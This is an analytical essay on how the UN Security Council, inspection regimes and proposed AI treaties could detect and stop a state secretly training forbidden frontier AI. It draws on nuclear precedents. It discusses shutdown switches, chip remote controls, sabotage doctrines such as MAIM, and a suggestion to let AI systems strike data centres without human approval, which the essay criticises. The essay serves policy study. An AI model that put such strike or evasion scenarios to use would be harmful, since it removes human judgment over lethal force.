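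Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, write that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is reassuring while the open projects continue to advance, but during a complete pause there would be no advancing open projects for the secret one to keep pace with. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's modelling of secret projects as a best guess with "substantial uncertainty", so any single detection delay, including the 30 days used above, is only illustrative.

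Early evidence also tends to be weaker, and some governments had already declined to vote for the finding on Syria's reactor because they doubted the evidence. An order for cooling equipment would persuade fewer governments than a photograph of a finished site. Governments could therefore spend the months gained by earlier detection arguing about what the evidence meant, unless the agreement made an undeclared data centre a violation in itself.

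### Would governments act faster if the danger were greater?

The long delays in the nuclear cases were mostly by choice. A government that believed a forbidden AI system could threaten its survival would have a strong reason to act sooner. The Council adopted sanctions eight days after North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017, compared with 82 days after the previous test.

A short breakout time did not create the same urgency in Iran's case. By March 2022, American officials thought Iran could make the uranium for a bomb in about a week, but the Board made no finding until June 2025, more than three years later. Governments were patient partly because American intelligence agencies still believed that Iran was not building a weapon. The governments were responding to what they thought Iran intended as well as to what it could do.

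Intentions might be even harder to judge with AI, since a state could present a forbidden model as a tool for medicine or industry. If the permanent members shared the most pessimistic forecasts of AI's dangers, weeks of bargaining could shrink to days. If only some of them did, the others might see a demand for immediate sanctions as an attempt to hold back a competitor. A greater danger could also make the violator's allies want the system for themselves.

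Faster Council action would help least against the fastest violations. Even if the Council voted on the day it received the evidence, it would be 27 days too late to stop the further training in the table and 30 days too late to stop publication.

### When would a Council decision stop the training?

A resolution does not switch off a computer. The comparisons so far end when the Council votes, but a violation ends only when the violator stops or someone makes it stop. The full condition is therefore:

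detection delay + response delay + time to take effect < breakout time

The last term could be very short, because if a government accepted the Council's demand, operators could cut the power to a data centre within minutes. Inspectors would still have to secure the saved copies of the model.

If a government refused to comply, the delay could last for years. Iran ignored the Council's July 2006 order to suspend enrichment, and the limits of the 2015 agreement took effect only in January 2016, nine and a half years later, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to that agreement, but by then it had built much of the programme the Council had ordered it to suspend.

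Sanctions on chips would have the same problem, over a shorter time. An embargo could delay or prevent the violation if the state is still equipping a data centre and needs deliveries, but a state that has begun training already has its chips. A lack of spare parts might slow a training run of nine or ten months as machines fail. If the run takes 29 days, even an embargo adopted on the first day would probably make no difference to the finished model.

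## Could Council action be prepared in advance so that it comes faster?

Governments could shorten the Security Council's response to an AI violation by agreeing beforehand on what would follow one. The Council has already used one such rule, known as snapback, which restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, 30 days after three governments gave notice. Similar rules could get inspectors to a suspected data centre within days, or require training to stop as soon as a treaty body found a violation. But each rule speeds up only part of the response, and the strongest ones would need the consent of governments that host frontier developers.

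### A standing resolution

On 10 January 2006, the day Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research, Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, proposed that the Council settle its response to safeguards violations before the next one occurred. It would adopt a binding resolution that named no country. If the IAEA later found a state in non-compliance, three steps would follow automatically, as listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006):

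- The Agency would get the inspection powers it needed to resolve its doubts.
- The state could no longer expect to leave the NPT and keep the benefit of improperly acquired material and equipment.
- The state would have to suspend sensitive work such as uranium enrichment.

If the Council agreed on a text in advance, it would not have to negotiate one after each finding. In Iran's case, that would have saved the 310 days between the IAEA Board's first finding and Resolution 1696.

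The fuller version of the plan, in *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2007), was less automatic. It kept the automatic suspension but let the state go on producing nuclear electricity. The new inspection powers, including prompt access to people, places and original documents, would require a second resolution on the state concerned. The Council would "automatically adopt" this resolution at the Agency's request, but Goldschmidt also assured the permanent members that they could veto it, so only the suspension would be certain.

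In 2018 Goldschmidt added a deadline. If the state was still not complying 60 days after the second resolution, the Council would meet immediately to adopt sanctions. The Council would not fix the sanctions in advance, and any permanent member could still veto them.

*The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (Ford, 2009) quotes a much harsher timetable proposed by Bennett Ramberg, a former American official. If a violator had not corrected a serious breach by a set date, the Council would give it two more weeks to reverse course. All trade with it would stop in week three and all commercial flights in week five, followed by a naval and air blockade in week seven and military action in week nine. Even this would be slow for AI, because a 29-day training run that began on the timetable's first day would finish at about the time the flights stopped.

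The Council has written general rules on terrorism and on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but it has not adopted any such resolution on safeguards violations. Goldschmidt thought members could agree more easily before a crisis, when nobody knew which state the rules would affect.

### Who would decide that a violation had occurred?

Ford, who attended Board meetings on Iran as an American official from 2003, found no convincing legal reason why the Council could not bind itself in this way, but he worried about the politics. In these proposals, a finding by the IAEA Board would trigger the automatic response. The Board would then in effect be deciding on Chapter VII measures, and governments would fight over the violator in Vienna. Ford thought the Board had already become badly politicised over Iran, when it only had to decide whether to inform the Council, a decision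 that took it more than three years.

The first Iranian case largely supports this objection. The first binding resolution came roughly 1,250 days after the evidence, and about 940 of those days passed before the Board made its finding. A standing resolution would have removed only the last 310 or so days, about a quarter of the total, unless it had also changed how the Board behaved.

Goldschmidt thinks that preparing the Council's action in advance would have sped up the Iran case. In 2003, many governments feared that reporting Iran would lead to sanctions. If they had known that the main consequence would be a compulsory suspension, the Europeans would have had no reason to give up the referral in exchange for a voluntary suspension, and the Board would most likely have reported Iran that November. The delay would then have been about nine months instead of 41.

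That is plausible, but automatic consequences could also make the Board more cautious. It avoided the word "non-compliance" over North Korea in February 1993, and would have had a stronger reason to avoid it if using it had triggered a binding order.

Goldschmidt proposed relying less on the Board's choice of words. Any report by the Director General to the Board about a particular state's failures would count as a report of non-compliance, whatever he called them. Under that rule, ElBaradei's report of June 2003 could have triggered the suspension only four months after inspectors found the undeclared material. But the pressure would then fall on one official and his inspectors. Goldschmidt acknowledged that they might become more reluctant to report, but trusted them because they knew the facts best. Ford, who accused ElBaradei of shielding Iran, would probably not have shared that trust.

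The second Iranian case fits Ford's account less well. The Board took almost seven years over it, but Iran's defenders did not have the votes to stop a finding or a referral. The Western governments that wanted action themselves held back, partly to leave time for talks and partly because Russia and China could veto any new measure. A standing resolution would have removed the veto threat, but a binding order might have disrupted the talks.

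Ford also objected to plans like Ramberg's because they would spare a violator that corrected the particular breach inspectors had found. Iran had repeatedly hidden a site, let inspectors in once somebody exposed it, and kept what it had learned there. Ford compared sparing such a violator to letting a caught burglar pay for the stolen goods.

The same problem would arise if a state could end an AI case by switching off its chips, because it would still have saved copies of its model. Goldschmidt's suspension is better designed for this, because it would last at least until the Agency had concluded that the state had nothing left undeclared.

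### Snapback

In 2015 the Council found a way round the veto for one country. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran, provided for the end of the earlier sanctions and set out how they could return:

1. A state that belongs to the agreement notifies the Council that it believes another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
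3. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Under snapback, keeping the sanctions on Iran lifted required a resolution with nine votes and no veto, whereas normally it is imposing sanctions that requires this. Russia and China could not block the sanctions by voting no, while Britain, France or the United States could restore them by vetoing the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* describes such a veto as a necessary step, but the sanctions would also return without one if the resolution received fewer than nine votes.

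This happened in 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August. South Korea, the Council's president in September, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September, and only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it (Amiri, 2025, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). A Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 and allow more time for talks failed on 26 September. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, which was already 28 September GMT, so sources give both dates.

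The restored measures included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and limits on Iran's missile programme. They took effect 30 days after the notice. In 2006, the Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran 322 days after the referral.

The three governments were not obliged to start snapback, and they had waited much longer before giving notice. They started the agreement's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and notified the Council 2,053 days later. By then Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the agreed limit, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). They probably acted when they did partly because the right to use snapback was about to expire, on 18 October 2025.

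Russia and China argue that the notice was invalid because the three governments had broken their own commitments under the agreement and had not completed its dispute procedure. That procedure allowed 15 days for a commission of the parties, 15 more for ministers or an advisory board, and five for a last attempt at a settlement. With the Council's 30 days, a full case would take at most 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. The three governments replied that they had met the conditions and followed the procedure exactly.

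A dispute over who may give notice had already arisen in August 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the agreement. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, but most of the Council disagreed, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

The UN Secretariat did recognise the sanctions in 2025 and notified member states of their return. Russia complained that it had also put the sanctions committee's website and list back online. But Russia and China have obstructed the committee's work. They blocked its quarterly report in June 2026, although the United States called the text entirely factual, and Russia promised to stop the Council from adopting any restrictions in the committee's name, according to the United Nations. Without a chair or experts, the committee has had few ways to find out who is breaking the sanctions. Associated Press (2026)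 reported that France was considering other ways to enforce them, possibly including a monitoring team outside the Council.

Snapback therefore led to a quick decision but could not secure the cooperation needed to enforce it. Two permanent members, both among the countries whose trade with Iran matters most, do not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

An AI version would also need sanctions written in advance. The Council had negotiated the sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, so nobody had to write new ones in 2025. For AI, the permanent members would have to agree on a full set of sanctions, such as bans on supplying chips and computing services, before anyone had broken the rules. They would also have to decide what to do about existing orders. Resolution 2231 protected contracts signed before the sanctions returned if the business was lawful at the time. Under a similar clause,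 a violator could order chips before the sanctions began and still receive them afterward.

A less famous paragraph of Resolution 2231 worked much faster. When a state wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear goods, a commission of the agreement's parties reviewed the sale. The commission's recommendation counted as approved by the Council unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. The paragraph dealt with trade permissions, but diplomats could use the same method for penalties. An AI treaty body could recommend halting a training run, and the halt would become binding a week later unless the Council rejected it.

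### Inspection deadlines measured in hours

Other rules save time earlier, while governments are still establishing the facts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That vote requires three-quarters of all the Executive Council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.

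The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches its border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) sets out the maximum times for the rest. The team reaches the site 24 to 36 hours after it enters the country. It may have to wait until 108 hours after entry to begin the inspection, which lasts up to 84 hours. Preliminary findings are due between 111 and 192 hours after entry, or five to eight and a half days counting the 12 hours' notice.

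The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a slightly slower procedure. Its executive council must vote on an inspection request within 96 hours, and the inspectors must reach the suspected state within six days of the request. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve the inspection. A divided council would therefore block it, whereas under the chemical convention the inspection would go ahead.

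Neither procedure appears to have been used. The test ban treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's staff have still stayed ready for one, and reported on their preparations in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

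Governments have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions one of the targets. On the convention's timetable, inspectors could have reported at about the time the missiles fell or a few days later. However, they would have needed Syria's cooperation and safe passage through a war. A search that found nothing might also have helped the Syrian government, and that risk may be one reason governments have avoided these inspections everywhere.

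An AI agreement could use the chemical rule almost unchanged, since a large data centre cannot be moved in 12 hours. Inspectors could examine the chips, power records and computing logs. A violator could still copy its model and delete some of the records before the inspectors arrived, so the agreement would also need safeguards such as sealed monitoring equipment already on site.

Strict deadlines could also answer part of Ford's objection. Governments can argue for years over whether a state's conduct amounts to non-compliance, but it is much easier to establish that inspectors who asked to enter a building on Tuesday were still outside on Thursday. If a standing resolution made a refused inspection sufficient grounds for a compulsory halt, no board would have to vote on the underlying violation. The accused state could still claim that the request was improper or that entry was unsafe,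 as Iran has done at its bombed sites.

### Emergency sessions of the General Assembly

If a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, can take up the case. The Assembly created this procedure in its 1950 resolution "Uniting for Peace". The Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours at the request of any nine members of the Council or a majority of the UN's members. The Council's vote to call the session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

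Governments have used the procedure several times, most recently over Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion. Two days later, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's objection. The Assembly met on 28 February, and on 2 March, six days after the invasion began, it demanded by 141 votes to five that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

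The Assembly can recommend almost anything the Council can order, including sanctions, but no state has to comply. A recommendation can still help governments that are already willing to act. In May 1951, during the Korean War, the Assembly recommended an embargo on shipments of arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea, and many governments applied it. A similar recommendation on chips could matter because few countries make them, but it would have little effect if one of the main producers voted against it.

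### What each device could save in an AI case

The table gives the shortest delay each procedure would allow if governments copied it for an AI agreement and used it immediately. This assumes that the AI body could meet on 72 hours' notice, as the IAEA Board can.

| Procedure | Shortest delay | Result | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing resolution | About 3 days from the inspectors' report | Binding order to halt training | No |
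| Snapback | 30 days from notice, or up to 65 with dispute steps | Sanctions agreed in advance | Once, in 2025 |
| Five-working-day rule | About 7 days from a recommendation | Binding order to halt training | Only for trade permissions |
| Challenge inspection | 5 to 8.5 days from notice | Preliminary findings | No |
| Test ban inspection rule | 4 days to a vote, 6 to the inspectors' arrival | Access for inspectors | No |
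| General Assembly emergency session | 1 day to meet, about 6 to a resolution | Recommendation | Yes |

A 30-day snapback would be too slow for the 29-day training run on 100,000 chips, even if another government gave notice on the day the run began. It would take effect in time for the 289-day run on 10,000 chips if notice came by day 259.

The best combination would be a challenge inspection followed by a standing resolution. Inspectors could report after five to eight and a half days, and the treaty body could meet three days later. A binding order could therefore follow about eight to twelve days after the notice, compared with 48 days for Iraq in 1991. If the first evidence of the 29-day run arrived by day 17, an order could still be issued before the run ended.

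Further training that takes three days would usually end before the inspectors finished. For longer runs, even an order that the state ignored would give other governments a legal basis to act before the run ended.

### Why would the United States or China agree?

A standing resolution or an AI snapback would itself need an ordinary Council vote, so any permanent member could veto its adoption. Ford asked why Russia and China would give up a veto that had served them well over Iran. The same question applies to the United States with AI.

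Goldschmidt's plan asked relatively little of the permanent members because it covered only states without nuclear weapons. They would have lost some of their power to protect friends, but they would not have exposed themselves to Council action. The United States and China would be exposed under an AI agreement worth having, since they host the leading developers. His argument that rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows whom they will affect is also weaker for AI, because the locations of most of the largest data centres are already known.

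Russia and China accepted the reversed veto in 2015, when the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). But the rule applied only to sanctions on Iran, lasted ten years and restored only sanctions that both countries had already voted for. In return, Iran got relief from those sanctions. The parties also declared that the agreement set no precedent for other states. After the 2025 dispute, Russia and China would probably be harder to persuade.

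One attraction of an AI snapback for Washington and Beijing is that each could bring sanctions on the other that the accused government could not veto. A government that feared its rival's cheating more than a false accusation might accept that arrangement. But under the Iranian rule, a party needed only to "believe" that a serious breach had occurred. Either country could use such a rule to hold back a competitor, and companies would suffer before anyone had checked the claim. Both would therefore probably insist on an inspection or a dispute procedure first, which would add days or weeks.

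They might accept fast inspections more readily. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and so have agreed in principle to admit inspectors at short notice. Each would gain access to the other's sites, and an inspection carries no penalty. The convention also lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. That protection would be harder to provide in an AI agreement, because the training run that inspectors want to check and the methods a company wants to hide are on the same machines.

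The permanent members could also promise to use the veto less. In 2018 Goldschmidt suggested they declare that, when a state withdraws from the NPT, none of them intends to veto sanctions unless another permanent member does too. The promise would be easier to give because it would not be legally binding. Even if it had covered every weapons case, it would have changed little so far, because Russia and China together vetoed both the North Korean sanctions of 2022 and the draft on the Iran experts in September 2026. It might matter more for AI, where the United States and China might each find it difficult to get another permanent member to join a veto.

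Ford concluded that an automatic procedure had a chance only if it was modest and mostly helped inspectors do their work. For AI, that would probably mean automatic access to a suspected data centre and a short compulsory pause, with any sanctions left to the Council. The pause would be costly for a developer with 100,000 idle chips, but if the inspectors found nothing wrong, the developer could resume training from its last saved copy and would have lost little more than the eight to twelve days.

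## What could stop a violator before the Council acts?

In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen "after detection". The debate was mostly about how to catch violators. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that catching them would not be enough, because a government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

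Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed four possible consequences of a violation: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Military measures that only restored that situation would also be a weak deterrent, because a cheater gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To punish the violator, the injured country would have to go further, spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

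Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had built many institutions for handling violations and had given the Security Council a role that Iklé had hardly anticipated. But a violation often threatens only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. A forbidden AI system might worry more countries because its effects could spread worldwide, but only if their governments believed it was dangerous.

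### Switching off a declared data centre

The fastest response is to cut the power to the chips, which takes minutes if inspectors are already in the building. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. The coalition's technical body would run the monitoring.

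American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could start, and either side could refuse. The technical body could pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities. If the body could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

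This last rule shifts the burden of proof. Iran kept enriching uranium for years while the IAEA's Board discussed its lack of cooperation. Under the draft, a similar lack of cooperation at a data centre would be reason enough to stop the work.

Some physical limits would prevent a violation without anyone responding. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that slow cables could let a data centre run finished models for its users but not train new ones.

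All of this depends on physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin inspections immediately, but the inspectors would need to enter the buildings, count the chips and install cameras. Remote controls built into the chips would reduce the need for access, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable government. They think engineers could add them to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

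Someone must also have the authority to use the switch. In the draft, the coalition's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, would hold the remote controls. The commentary mentions a stronger option in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters, but the draft does not include it.

Inspectors could not keep the power off if the host government sent police to remove them. But expelling them would alert other governments at once, as it did when North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002.

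A shutdown must also reach every place where a system is running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many of them, so there is "no single plug to pull". The article covers companies stopping their own AI agents, but a government trying to shut down a forbidden model would face the same difficulty once the model was running at several sites.

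None of these measures works at an undeclared site, which has no inspectors, cameras or agreed switch. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate that a secret project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. That many chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days. Other governments would have to find the site before they could decide what to do about it.

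### Decisions by the agreement's own body

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can take the matter to the Executive Council. It can also request a challenge inspection without waiting for the explanation. Once the Executive Council approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.

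The drafters hope this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they resort to force, though they say the five-day limit may need to be shorter. It probably would need to be, because a run on 10,000 chips could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 2.9 days, before the accused government had to explain itself. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days, leaving more than three weeks after the explanation.

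The Executive Council has no deadline, and its voting rules are a more serious problem. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Neither would have to abstain when accused, unlike in a vote on a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself, much as it can veto a Security Council resolution.

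*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier design written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an executive council of 15 members. The Security Council's permanent members get five of the seats, but decisions need only a majority, so the other members could outvote an accused permanent member. That would be a much better way to enforce the rules against everyone, though Washington and Beijing seem less likely to accept it. The two-member council is more realistic, but it would work mainly against third countries.

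If the Executive Council in the 2025 draft found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Losing hardware would be a far heavier penalty than the loss of voting rights that the OPCW imposed on Syria. The draft also presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to any country outside the agreement, so a government that left would face an embargo without a new vote.

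An embargo works too slowly against a state that already has the chips it needs, and it must also be enforced. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that checks on buyers are meant to detect violations, and that governments must follow up with investigations.

The draft is also meant to make an open breakout harder. A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the NPT, and use that time to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that the consequences North Korea faced did not stop its nuclear programme. A government determined to leave could also ignore the notice period, but other governments would then know about the violation immediately.

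### Resuming development

The other parties could also end their own pause, but new models would take weeks or months to train. This helps only if they restart before the violator catches up, as Gan's condition shows.

This is Iklé's restorative measure, and it has the weakness he described. A violator that would have preferred a race from the start loses nothing by being caught. The responding government would also bring back the danger it joined the agreement to avoid.

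Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, shows how this danger could grow. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers slow software progress but keep adding chips.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the deal then collapsed. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (about 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (roughly 600 times faster).

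That prospect might deter violations, since nobody could be confident of winning such a race. But Forethought points out that a government that feared its rival was about to cheat would be tempted to cheat first. Forethought leans towards limiting chips and letting software advance slowly instead. This would make a collapse of the agreement less explosive, although new software methods would be more likely than chips to reach secret projects.

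### Sabotage and force

States can also destroy facilities they cannot inspect, and they can do so quickly if they have already prepared the attack. Israel struck Iran one day after the Board's finding of June 2025.

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues permits "Protective Actions" against members and non-members. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may act alone, without a vote, if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must publicly state what it is attacking and what would end the attack. It may not take territory or try to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council needs consensus,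 the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

The draft reduces the evidence required by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Governments would not have to argue about the violator's intentions, as they did over Iran. But the limit of 10^24 operations is lower than the number the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so a state could in principle be bombed for training a model weaker than one already in wide use.

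The draft gives the Security Council a small role. An appeal to the Security Council is one of the steps that should come before force, along with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, but a government may skip them all in an emergency. According to the commentary, the Executive Council may also pass its recommendations to the Security Council, as the OPCW can, but it doesn't have to, and no one has to wait for the Security Council to respond.

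*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, even without an agreement. The methods range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because the other would destroy it in return.

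Plan A proposes a treaty that would make each country's data centres vulnerable to the other. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government. If China detected an American violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Plan A's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that placing the data centres abroad would let a rival destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

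| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Any member, alone | Credible evidence of forbidden development | Sanctions first if time allows, then sabotage, seizure or attack |
| AI Futures Project | The rival government | A detected breach of the deal | Chips stop working and the rival destroys the data centres |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any rival, alone | A bid for AI dominance, with or without an agreement | Sabotage, from cyberattacks to physical strikes |

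Forethought doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat. Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack in the nuclear case, but in Plan A it would discourage enforcement. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would expect to lose its own, whereas if it joined the race, both countries would keep theirs.

China would also come out of the exchange weaker. In the scenario's 2040, it has a little over half as much computing power as the United States. Both countries also store some older chips where the threat can't reach them, but China's stock is a tenth the size of the United States'. The destruction would have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

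These objections are strong, but they apply less to a small violator, because the United States and China could destroy a third country's secret data centre without losing their own.

Critics have also questioned deliberately making data centres vulnerable. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerability does not necessarily bring stability, and that Canada and Mongolia would have interests of their own. The forum post *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls MAIM unrealistic and recommends making AI systems harder to attack instead.

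### The case against acting fast

A government that responds within hours has little time to check whether a violation is real. Suppose, as an invented example, that inspectors monitor 500 data centres and each centre produces a false alarm once every 20 years on average. That makes 25 false alarms a year, so if a real violation occurs once every five years, there will be 125 false alarms for each real violation. When violations are rare, even good monitoring produces mostly false alarms.

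Weak evidence can justify cutting the power while inspectors look more closely, because a mistaken pause delays a developer by only a few days. An air strike requires stronger evidence, because a mistaken one can kill people and start a war. The danger of a mistaken strike also counts against Forethought's suggestion to make Plan A's threat believable by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval.

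Governments have acted on disputed evidence before. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons. Roberts writes that the United States apparently never persuaded its critics that the factory had made such weapons. He adds that many American allies had come to consider the United States unreliable in finding and sharing evidence of violations, although some may have found it easier to question the evidence than to act on it.

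The risk of escalation is greatest if the accused state has nuclear weapons. Members might promise under Article XII not to treat an attack as aggression, but a government that has been attacked may not keep that promise, and non-members would not have made it. The attacked state might also fear that the strike on its data centres was the start of a larger war.

Even a successful strike may not end a programme. Iraq decided to start a secret enrichment programme a few months after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981.

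The Osirak strike also shows the legal problem. Twelve days later, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for violating the UN Charter. It imposed no sanctions, but it responded in less than half the time it later took to act when Iraq itself was referred to it.

The Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Governments generally accept only two exceptions: authorisation by the Council, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen. Scher and colleagues go further and argue that the speed and scale of the threat from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. They also cite the Council's Chapter VII powers as a precedent, but individual states do not have those powers.

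A training run is not an armed attack, and experts disagree about whether it would lead to a catastrophe, so most governments would probably reject the argument today that attacking one is self-defense. Writing the argument into a treaty would not settle the matter, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. Members might argue that each of them consented to such attacks by joining. But lawyers dispute whether a state can consent to an attack in advance, and a non-member would not have consented.

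The slower responses raise fewer legal problems. A government can usually stop selling chips or restart its own research without anyone's permission. Some cyberattacks may also do too little damage to count as a use of force.

### The Council as a second stage

Article 51 already lets states defend themselves before the Council acts. A state that does so must report to the Council immediately, and its right to act lasts only "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace". An AI agreement could apply the same sequence to milder measures. Inspectors or a coalition would stop the training, and the Council would then decide whether to confirm, widen or end those measures.

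The Council has sometimes confirmed action that others took without it. West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war in August 1990. The Council praised their efforts the following January and imposed an arms embargo on Liberia in November 1992. The Council acted far too slowly for a first response, but the troops were already there. Confirmation would be useful after a disputed AI shutdown, because governments that had doubted the evidence could rely on the Council's decision. A coalition might also be more careful if it expected to have to defend its evidence in public.

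Only the Council could extend an embargo to the whole world. If a coalition had stopped supplying chips to a violator but countries outside the agreement kept selling to it, a resolution passed two months later could still prohibit those sales.

The Council can also help end a confrontation it could not prevent. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March 1999 without the Council's authorisation, which Russia and China would have vetoed. The Council never approved the bombing, but 78 days after it began, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which authorised peacekeepers and a temporary UN administration. After an attack on a data centre, a similar resolution could send inspectors back in and set the conditions for lifting sanctions.

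The veto would still matter at this stage, and its effect would depend on what happened to emergency measures if the Council did nothing. If they lapsed unless the Council confirmed them, one permanent member could protect the violator by vetoing confirmation. If they continued until the Council ended them, a permanent member that had imposed them could veto their removal indefinitely, even after the violator had complied.

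The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits on training at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This rule could be adapted for an embargo, which would expire after 30 days unless the agreement's own body or the Security Council renewed it. A power cut could instead last until inspectors certified the site, so that neither the violator's friends nor its rivals controlled when it ended. Neither rule would work for an air strike, because the Security Council could condemn the strike afterwards but could not reverse it.
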